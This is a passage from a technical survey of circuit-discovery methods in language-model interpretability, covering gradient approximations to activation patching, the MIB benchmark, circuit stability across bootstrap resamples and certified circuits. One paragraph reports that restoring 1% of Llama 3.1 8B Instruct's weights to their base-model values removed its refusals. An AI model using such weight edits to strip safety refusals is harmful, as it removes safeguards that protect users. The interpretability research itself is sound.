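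Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP\* in 2024 to address two failures of attribution patching. The first occurs when attention weights saturate, which makes the gradient a poor guide to the effect of a patch. AtP\* therefore computes the exact weights when a patch changes a query or key. The second occurs when positive and negative effects along different routes nearly cancel, so that a small error in either can exceed their total. To reduce this problem, AtP\* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the results.

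RelP (relevance patching) takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching but changes the rules of the backward pass. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) treat attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation step as constants, and replace the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. On 100 IOI prompt pairs, this raised the correlation with exact patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

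Zhang and Wang add the second-order term from the Taylor formula, which takes one extra backward pass per component. They also flag a component when the size of this term relative to the first-order estimate reaches 0.3, as a warning that the estimate may be inaccurate. For the tanh patch from 3 to 0, the ratio is 3.0. The table applies each idea to the tanh example, using midpoints for the integrated gradients and extending RelP's rule for activation functions to tanh.

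| Method | Change from 3 to 0 | Change from 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.995 | −0.233 |
| Attribution patching | −0.030 | −0.020 |
| With the second-order term | −0.118 | −0.059 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | −0.995 | −0.229 |
| RelP | −0.995 | −0.663 |

RelP is exact when the replacement is 0, because its rule uses the straight line from the current point to the origin. For other replacements, it can have a large error. The second-order term helps, but the curve is so flat at the starting point that its shape there gives too little information about its values further along.

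Results in real models are similarly uneven. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the single second-order correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while splitting the patch into five smaller steps brought it down to 18%. On IOI in GPT-2, five steps reduced the error from 18% to 3%. For factual recall in Pythia-410M, however, the error was still 64% after ten steps of integrated gradients. Zhang and Wang moved one component at a time, so the method should approach the exact effect. Either the score changes very abruptly between steps, or the estimate and the exact patch don't measure quite the same intervention.

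### Two robot-control models

Agreement between gradient estimates and exact patches in one model is poor evidence that they will agree in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the two in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction, for example by swapping "left" for "right", replacing an object with one not in the scene, or deleting the text. They then patched the residual stream in the part of each model that generates movements. The score was the error between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration.

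The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The worst failures in π0.5 came from reversed directions. At four layers, the estimates were close to zero while exact patching gave clearly negative effects, down to about −0.35. Leaving out all the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so these cases don't explain the whole problem, although the rank correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.251.

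Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear steps accumulate between the patched layer and the output, which would make estimates worst in early layers. This fits the results for reversed directions, but for the other changes to the instruction, the estimates followed the exact effects reasonably well in early layers and fell further short in later ones. The two models also differ in size, training and how language reaches the movement module, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters.

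### Checking a sample

Researchers should compare a sample of gradient estimates with exact patching results for each new model and each new kind of counterfactual. The sample should include small estimates as well as large ones. Checking only the largest estimates catches false positives but misses important components whose estimates are near zero because of saturation.

Checking a random sample of the connections with small estimates also limits how many important ones the method could have missed. If a researcher draws 60 of these connections at random and exact patching confirms that none of them matters, then with 95% confidence, no more than about 5% of all connections with small estimates matter. In GPT-2 small that could still be around 1,600 connections, so a check this short can't show that a circuit is complete, though it can reveal a broken method.

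Measuring some components exactly can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. Their method samples evenly from components with small, medium and large estimates and measures the sampled components exactly. It then adds the sample's median error to every other estimate and uses the remaining computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

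The errors in gradient estimates are also similar across prompts from the same task, so measuring a component's effect directly on a few prompts can help correct its estimated average effect on later ones. For factual completion, this correction removed 75% to 79% of the error in the estimated averages. The method only corrects the effects of single components, and even if those are accurate, the top-ranked components may not form a good circuit.

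### Scoring a whole circuit

Faithfulness is the usual score for a circuit. It applies the recovery formula to a whole set of components:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it disabled, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything disabled.

A circuit's faithfulness depends on the replacement values, as Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. It also depends on whether the researcher disables components or connections. Suppose a proposed circuit is a single path in which $A$ feeds $B$ and $B$ feeds the output. In the full model, $B$ adds 3 to the score, $A$ adds 1 through a direct connection to the output, and other components add 2, for a total of 6. With everything disabled, the score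 is 0. If the researcher disables the other components, $A$ keeps its direct connection, so the score is 4 and faithfulness is 4/6, or 0.67. If the researcher instead disables every connection outside the path, the score is 3 and faithfulness is 0.50.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardises these choices so that researchers can compare methods on equal terms. Its circuit track tests how well methods find the components and connections behind a behaviour, and its causal variable track tests how well they locate where a model stores a particular piece of information, such as the digit carried in an addition.

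Both tracks use IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The variable track adds questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model is at least 75% accurate on it. Entrants upload their results, and the organisers score them on private test examples.

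In the circuit track, each method supplies nine circuits, containing from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. The benchmark disables everything else with counterfactual values and summarises the curve of faithfulness against size $k$ in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model, and its best value is 0. The two metrics can conflict. For example, a circuit for IOI that leaves out the negative name movers may favour the right name more strongly than the full model does, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

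*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on the benchmark. The table gives results on IOI for two models.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | – | – |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, input version | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
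| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Filtering out connections with unstable signs | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Scoring whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Integrated gradients score clearly better than plain EAP on CPR. Averaging several methods gave the best CPR in both models. Filtering out connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data gave the best or joint best CMD. Whole-path scoring did well on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen-2.5, which is another reason not to choose a method from results on GPT-2 alone.

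Exact patching doesn't rank first on the benchmark for either model. Its scores are correct for each connection separately, but connections can interact, so the highest-scoring ones may not form the best group. A method's agreement with exact patching therefore doesn't determine its rank on the benchmark.

The CPR and CMD columns must describe different circuits. If the area under a curve (CPR) is 2.43, the area between that curve and 1 (CMD) must be at least 1.43, not 0.03. A method's scores can produce different circuits depending on whether the researcher keeps the connections that help most or those with the largest effects of either sign. A high CPR and a low CMD for the same method therefore don't show that it found one circuit that does well on both.

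In the variable track, DAS was the strongest baseline on most variables. When the variable was a city's continent in Llama-3.1, 75% of DAS patches produced the predicted result, averaged over layers and counterfactual datasets, compared with 53% when patching the whole activation. The one team that entered this track added a nonlinear function to DAS and reached 84%. Arad and colleagues caution that very flexible functions may find features that the model doesn't use.

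Studdiford and Misra (2026) also found, in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, that DAS was the most effective of four methods for switching verbs between singular and plural, this time in models that take images as well as text. But the experiments with planted pathways showed that DAS can succeed by a route the model does not normally use.

### A new leader and a dispute over the score

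In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported in *Matryoshka attribution* that their method, MAttr, ranked first in the circuit track, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns one score per component or connection. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring items, replaces the rest with counterfactual values and adjusts the scores to strengthen the right answer. The scores give a single ranking, from which researchers can take a circuit of any size.

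Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Logit differences have no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can offset poor faithfulness at others. CPR also uses a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits with less than 10% of the model's connections account for only a tenth of the range. A random ordering scores about 0.25 because faithfulness rises to 1 when the circuit becomes the whole model. They propose an additional measure based on how often the circuit prefers the right answer, with more weight on small circuits.

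A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) showed that the choice of measure can change which method looks better. It compared MAttr's published circuits with those of its own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's public test examples, using components rather than connections. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model, but its average CMD over twelve combinations of model and task was 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. A random ordering of connections scores about 0.7 in the shared task, so by this measure MAttr's circuits resemble the full model very little.

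JuntaLearner searches for groups of components whose removal destroys the behaviour. It samples sets of components, patches all the components in each set at once, and gradually shrinks the sets. In some runs it also holds later components at their clean values so that backup heads can't compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues score the result with two further measures. "Kill" is the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit takes its counterfactual values. "Net" is kill minus the average damage that removing the same components does to other tasks. A circuit with a kill score of 0.8 on its own task and scores of 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0 on four others has a net score of 0.65.

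These measures reveal a weakness that faithfulness can't. In Qwen3-1.7B, heads chosen by EAP-IG had kill scores close to the best on four of five tasks, but negative net scores on three. The same heads repeatedly ranked at the top for different tasks, so removing them damaged the model generally.

The table gives averages over fifteen combinations of model and task, with extra weight on small circuits and no credit for overshooting.

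| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of each head, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Each learned method does best on the measure closest to its own training. MAttr trains by disabling everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, and JuntaLearner trains by disabling the circuit, as the kill test does. Exact noising of one head at a time performs nearly as well as JuntaLearner, even though it ignores interactions between heads. JuntaLearner's main advantage over exact noising is speed on a large model. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact noising. Exact noising was faster on the two smaller models.

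### Models whose circuits are known

Nobody knows the correct circuit in an ordinary trained model, so a benchmark can test only the effects of a proposed circuit. In compiled transformers, such as those that Tracr produces, the correct circuit is known because the weights come from a known program. The semi-synthetic transformers in InterpBench are instead trained so that swapping activations inside a chosen circuit has the effect that a chosen program predicts, while components outside the circuit have little influence. Their weights look more like those of an ordinary trained model than compiled weights do.

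The benchmark includes InterpBench and scores how well each method ranks the true connections above the others. Random ordering scored 0.44, plain EAP 0.73, the input version of EAP-IG 0.71 and the version that interpolates activations 0.81. EAP with mean values scored 0.78, ahead of EAP with counterfactual values. On IOI in GPT-2, the order is reversed, with a CMD (where lower is better) of 0.29 for mean values and 0.03 for counterfactual ones. The reversal is partly due to the test, which disables components with counterfactual values and so favours methods that do the same. Still, ranking well on known circuits doesn't predict ranking well on natural models.

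Known circuits are most useful for catching methods that fail outright. A method that can't recover a known circuit from a small network is unlikely to do better on Llama. Success is weaker evidence, because these networks perform small, well-defined tasks and their designers keep the rest of the network from interfering. Compiled models also have near-zero interaction, so they hardly test for the errors that backup heads cause. Each of these networks has one correct circuit by construction, whereas a language model may use several overlapping mechanisms for the same behaviour.

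### Does the largest effect show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which MLP layers to edit, assuming that changing the weights of a component that stores a fact is a good way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that tracing effects gave no insight into which MLP layer would be best to edit when replacing one fact with another. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing effects were small. In one variant of the editing task, tracing effects were related to editing success, but knowing which layer was edited predicted success far better.

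The residual stream makes this result less strange. Suppose one MLP adds 3 to the logit for "Paris" and a later MLP adds nothing to either "Paris" or "Rome". Tracing correctly attributes the answer to the first MLP. But an editor can change the later one so that it adds 6 to "Rome", which flips the answer without moving the stored fact. Editing therefore tests whether a layer can override the output, rather than whether it normally contributes, which is what patching tests.

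Makelov and colleagues later gave a more specific explanation in their work on misleading directions, showing that patching along one direction in an MLP layer corresponds to a simple edit of that layer's weights. An edit can therefore work for the same reason as a misleading patch, by activating a route the model doesn't normally use. Both results count against using a successful edit as proof of where a fact is stored, but they don't show that causal tracing was wrong about the unedited model.

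Another approach measures the effect of changing the weights directly. Arora and colleagues applied MAttr to the weight differences between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and its base model. They used a judge's scores of whether the model refused requests to search for the weight changes responsible for refusals. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base-model values removed refusals while preserving the model's other abilities. The search had the same objective as the edit, so its success doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. The result suggests that someone who wants to edit a model should rank locations by trial edits and reserve activation patching for studying how the unedited model works.

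## Repeating the analysis with other examples and settings

A component's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so a published figure is an estimate based on the prompts the researcher used. Different prompts would give a somewhat different estimate, as would a different gradient method or replacement value. Researchers can measure how much the estimate varies with the prompts and with these settings without retraining the model.

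### Three measures of variation

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. If disabling a connection lowers the logit by 1 on half the prompts and by 3 on the other half, the mean drop is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the CV is 0.5.

An average over many prompts can be reliable even when the CV across prompts is 0.5. The standard error of an average over $n$ independent prompts is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With a mean of 2 logits and a standard deviation of 1 logit, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.1 logits, or 5% of the mean. Rankings are less reliable. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.50 and 0.51, a sample estimates each with an independent standard error of 0.05, and only the one with the higher estimate is included in the circuit. The weaker connection would be included in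 about 44% of samples.

The bootstrap estimates this kind of variation from a single dataset. If the dataset has 500 prompts, software draws 500 from it at random with replacement, so some prompts occur several times and about 37% don't occur at all. The researcher reruns the whole analysis on this resample, repeats the process perhaps 100 times, and examines the spread of the results.

The usual measure of spread for circuits is the average Jaccard index between pairs. Two circuits of 20 edges (connections between components) that share 14 have 26 different edges between them, so they score 14/26, or about 0.54. Two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small would rarely share even one, so the score expected by chance is almost zero. The index also depends on circuit size, so a 20-edge circuit that lies inside a 200-edge circuit scores 0.10 against it.

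### How much circuits change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Their tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement.

They first calculated the exact effect of noising each edge of GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, on the IOI and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they estimated the same effects with EAP, a gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so EAP added noise to the real differences between prompts. They describe this as a signal-to-noise ratio below 1, which is true of a single prompt, but an average over hundreds of prompts is much more precise.

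They then used EAP-IG to search for circuits and repeated the search on 100 bootstrap resamples, on new datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
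| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Reported average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on agreement are probably trivial, because the search returned a single edge for that task under almost every setting. The averages also cover different tasks. On the five combinations that have all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

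Bootstrapping changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new sample of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise. But the bootstrapped IOI circuits for Llama disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Resampling the same prompts shouldn't increase disagreement that much on its own, so the runs may also have differed in some other way.

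### Changing the settings

In the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of gradient method, replacement value and averaging rule, and compared the circuit each one produced with the median circuit. The lowest overlap was 0.086 for the greater-than task and 0.071 for the IOI task.

For greater-than, a score of 0.086 comes from a 10-edge circuit and a 28-edge circuit that shared three edges. They disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so their error rates gave no reason to prefer one to the other. For IOI, a 9-edge circuit and a 6-edge circuit shared one edge. All the IOI circuits in this comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are weak evidence of how the model does the task.

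Some scores are low only because the circuits differ greatly in size. For IOI in the base Llama model, one method returned a circuit of 448 edges, which scored 0.016 against a median circuit of seven edges. That score is 7/448, so the larger circuit must contain all seven.

A wider test on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small varied the data and several settings together, and produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and just four appeared in more than 80%. The most frequent was the edge from MLP 10 to the output (92%). Head 9.1's edge to the output, which is also part of Hanna and colleagues' circuit, appeared in only 52%.

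Results can also depend on the strength of the corruption. When Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to GPT-2 small's input embeddings at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, the CV of the overlap between circuits was highest at an amplitude of about 0.2. Small and large corruptions can disrupt different parts of the computation, so a change of circuit between amplitudes isn't necessarily an error. But a circuit found at one amplitude may not apply at another.

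They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. At an index of 0.8, two circuits of 20 edges share about 18 of them. Only the single-edge circuit in the table above meets this standard. They concede that the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could fail because its minor edges change, even if its important ones stay the same.

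### Different circuits with the same function

Suppose a behaviour requires edge P and either Q1 or Q2, which have the same effect. A search for a small circuit may return P and Q1 on one sample and P and Q2 on another. These circuits work equally well but have a Jaccard index of 0.33.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar pattern in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their task, a prompt lists random words and then repeats the first five, and the model must predict the word that originally came next. They kept the task the same and varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. With three fresh samples per condition, this gave 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC, an automated search that patches one edge at a time and removes it if the output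 barely changes.

The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for pairs from the same frequency band and 0.366 for pairs from different bands. The gap between same-band and different-band pairs was small in every model (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically reliable, which might suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether edges found in only one of five conditions were specific to that condition. They started with the edges found in all five and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones.

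The edges common to all five conditions did not recover the full circuit's accuracy, reaching only 14% of it in the largest model. Including every edge that occurred in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. In the invented example, requiring an edge to occur in every circuit would discard both Q1 and Q2, which suggests why the stricter set performed poorly.

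### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The weakness of the strict core is easy to miss because many studies disable only whole components. A component with one selected outgoing edge then keeps all its other outgoing edges too. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation, as opposed to edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges.

In the largest Pythia model, the strict core had an accuracy of 0.12 at the edge level and about 0.97 at the source level. Across the five models, the difference between the two levels ranged from 0.22 to 0.85. A source-level score can therefore support a claim about which components matter, but not about which connections matter.

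### Could the tests have found a real difference?

A method that never detects different mechanisms would also have found the Pythia circuits interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case in which they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the opening token, each model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

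Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the later attention heads damaged only the copying rule, and disabling the later MLPs damaged only the memorised rule. The researchers ran their full procedure on these six.

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy of a circuit | 0.999 | 0.577 |

Circuits of this size would have a Jaccard index of 0.141 by chance. The accuracy of 0.577 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between two answers. The control is convincing for mechanisms that separate this cleanly, but it is weaker evidence about partly overlapping mechanisms in a large pretrained model.

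The Pythia circuits were not perfectly interchangeable either. Edges found in one condition had a small advantage in that condition, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The researchers attribute this advantage to replacing activations with resampled values, because it vanished when they set activations to zero instead. But zeroing left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so this is weak evidence. In the largest model, circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rare words, while circuits from rare words scored 92.1% on common ones. The circuits from rare words were larger, which may explain the difference.

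Repeating the analysis with subject-verb agreement produced another 75 circuits. Edges found in one frequency band gave 94% to 99% as much benefit in the other bands, but circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger.

### What a difference between circuits means

Together, the two papers imply that a difference between circuits may come from sampling noise, a choice between equivalent routes, or different mechanisms. The Jaccard index can't distinguish these causes. Finding a good circuit also doesn't show that it is the only one.

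However, the Pythia results don't show that the differing circuits Méloux and colleagues found were interchangeable. The Pythia circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model, whereas many of the Llama circuits reproduced their model poorly. The search method may partly explain this difference. When Bayat Makou and colleagues limited EAP-IG to as many edges as ACDC had used, its circuits recovered at most 15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger Pythia models.

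### Circuits that fail on variants of the same task

Changing the form of the prompt can matter more than changing how common its words are. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with two or three names, or in the active or passive voice. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the model could do the task. They tested 136 pairs of variants by running each circuit on the other variant's prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

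One task lists which object is in which box and then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, so differences in circuit size can't explain the drop.

The 86 one-way transfers are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues recorded a failure whenever the loss of faithfulness exceeded the variation from bootstrapping the test prompts, so a small but measurable loss counts the same as a collapse. A transfer may also fail in only one direction because one variant needs everything the other needs plus an extra step. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, four from IOI and three from the box task, are better evidence of different mechanisms.

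Edge overlap was again a weak predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. The table shows faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B for circuits found on addition problems, on the box task and on an equal mixture of both.

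| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Someone with only the mixed dataset would see good faithfulness and might look for a single algorithm that doesn't exist.

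Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits. For the seven pairs with no transfer, this mostly put the two variants into different groups. The resulting circuits clearly divided the variants in four pairs, compared with two pairs for random groups. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than chance, so it can help find candidates for a transfer test but cannot replace the test.

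### Circuits that are the same for every task

High stability can also be uninformative. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected on at least half the prompts. They built circuits separately from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and from single MLP neurons.

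In the table, "reuse" is the typical share of one prompt's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. The "specificity gap" is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is disabled, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is disabled.

| Units | Method | Reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
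| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The component circuits recurred across prompts, but their effects barely differed between tasks. For most tasks, disabling them did more harm than disabling an equal number of random components of the same type. But the circuits seem to consist largely of parts the model needs for everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

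Components found in only one of two circuits aren't reliably task-specific. For most tasks, disabling these components hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception. When Li and Subramani disabled its exclusive components, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

By contrast, intervening on the neuron circuits mostly damaged performance on their own task, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

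The component circuits also depended more on the method than on the task. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks, but only 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. A bootstrap would not reveal this problem, because a search that returned the same MLP blocks for every task would score close to 1.

### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated searches to decide which components to keep in a circuit. The method, which works with any circuit search algorithm, deletes each example with a fixed probability $p$, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if its selection rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$ after allowing for sampling error.

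This gives a guarantee against small changes to the dataset. If someone edits $r$ examples, the random deletion removes all the edited ones with probability $p^r$, and the edit then makes no difference. The selection rate can therefore change by at most $1 - p^r$, and it stays at or above one half as long as

$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

With the usual image settings of $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced example. Covering five such changes would require deleting about 89% of the examples in every run.

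Anani and colleagues state that the certified decision stays the same, but the formula guarantees only a majority. Suppose a search always selects a component unless one particular example is present. Adding that example lowers the selection rate from 100% to 60%, so the component no longer passes the 95% threshold.

Certified circuits were tested mainly on image classifiers, and also on GPT-2 small. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the certified circuit used 12.9% of the edges and the ordinary EAP-IG circuit used 30%, both with perfect accuracy. The image results are harder to interpret, although they look more impressive. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. A circuit that outperforms its model by that much is not reproducing the model's behaviour. Each circuit was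 also tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score.

### A procedure for reporting a circuit

These results suggest five checks, in roughly this order.

1. **Bootstrap the whole search.** Report the average Jaccard index together with the circuit's size and its error, because the index means little without them. With a slow method, 100 resamples may be too expensive. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or ten hours each. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three independent samples, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.
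2. **Vary the settings.** Repeat the search with another gradient method, replacement value and averaging rule, and with several noise amplitudes if the corruption uses noise. When two circuits differ greatly in size, also report what share of the smaller one lies inside the larger.
3. **Test transfer.** Run each circuit on the prompts that produced the others, including variants of the task, with edge-level evaluation. Disable it on unrelated tasks as well, to check that it is specific.
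4. **Compare with random sets.** Draw sets with the same number of edges or components and the same mix of types. Test them both by keeping only the set and by disabling it.
5. **Keep the edges that recur, then test them again.** A majority rule removes edges that a single sample happened to favour. It can also remove two equivalent routes if each appears in fewer than half the circuits, so the final set needs its own test on new prompts.

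Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) carried out several of these checks in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They looked for the circuit that makes a model expect a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing after "The bridge was flooded by the". In four models, they increased the circuit's size until its faithfulness reached 85%. Random sets of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Searches on three samples of prompts found circuits that overlapped with a Jaccard index between 0.8 and 1.0.

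The good overlap applies to a selected group of prompts. Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the model showed the expected preference (45% to 50% of them), and then only those with a clear margin. Transfer to related tasks was uneven, and they concluded they had not found a universal circuit for telling living things from objects.

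## Repeating the analysis on models trained from other random seeds

A circuit can pass all of these checks and still be specific to one training run, because every check uses the same trained weights. Researchers who retrain the model from other seeds must decide which components to compare across models, a problem that doesn't arise within a single model.

### Why head 9.9 has no automatic counterpart

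A transformer layer adds up the outputs of its attention heads, so their order makes no difference. Swapping all the weights of heads 9.9 and 9.4 would not change the function the model computes. The 12 heads of one layer in GPT-2 small have 479,001,600 equivalent orders, and the neurons of an MLP layer can be reordered in the same way. Training doesn't favour any of these orders, because the initial weights of every head in a layer are drawn from the same random distribution. If two training runs each produce exactly one name mover in layer 9, the chance that both have it at the same index is 1 in 12.

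In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks researchers who call two circuits "the same" to specify in what respect. Trott suggests five respects: their function, their position, when they appear during training, how they relate to other components, and the geometry of their weights or activations.

A role can move between layers when a model is retrained, even though layers, unlike heads, have a fixed order. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, uses the word "marinated" to interpret "lamb" in "marinated lamb". They looked for the head that attended most strongly from the noun to the word that clarified it. In nine retrained versions, this head was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise.

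### Matching by attention, effect or role

The simplest way to match heads is to run both models on the same prompts and pair the heads with the most similar attention patterns. But an attention pattern shows only where a head takes information from, so this method can pair heads that attend to the same word but write opposite things to the residual stream, as the name movers and negative name movers in the IOI circuit do.

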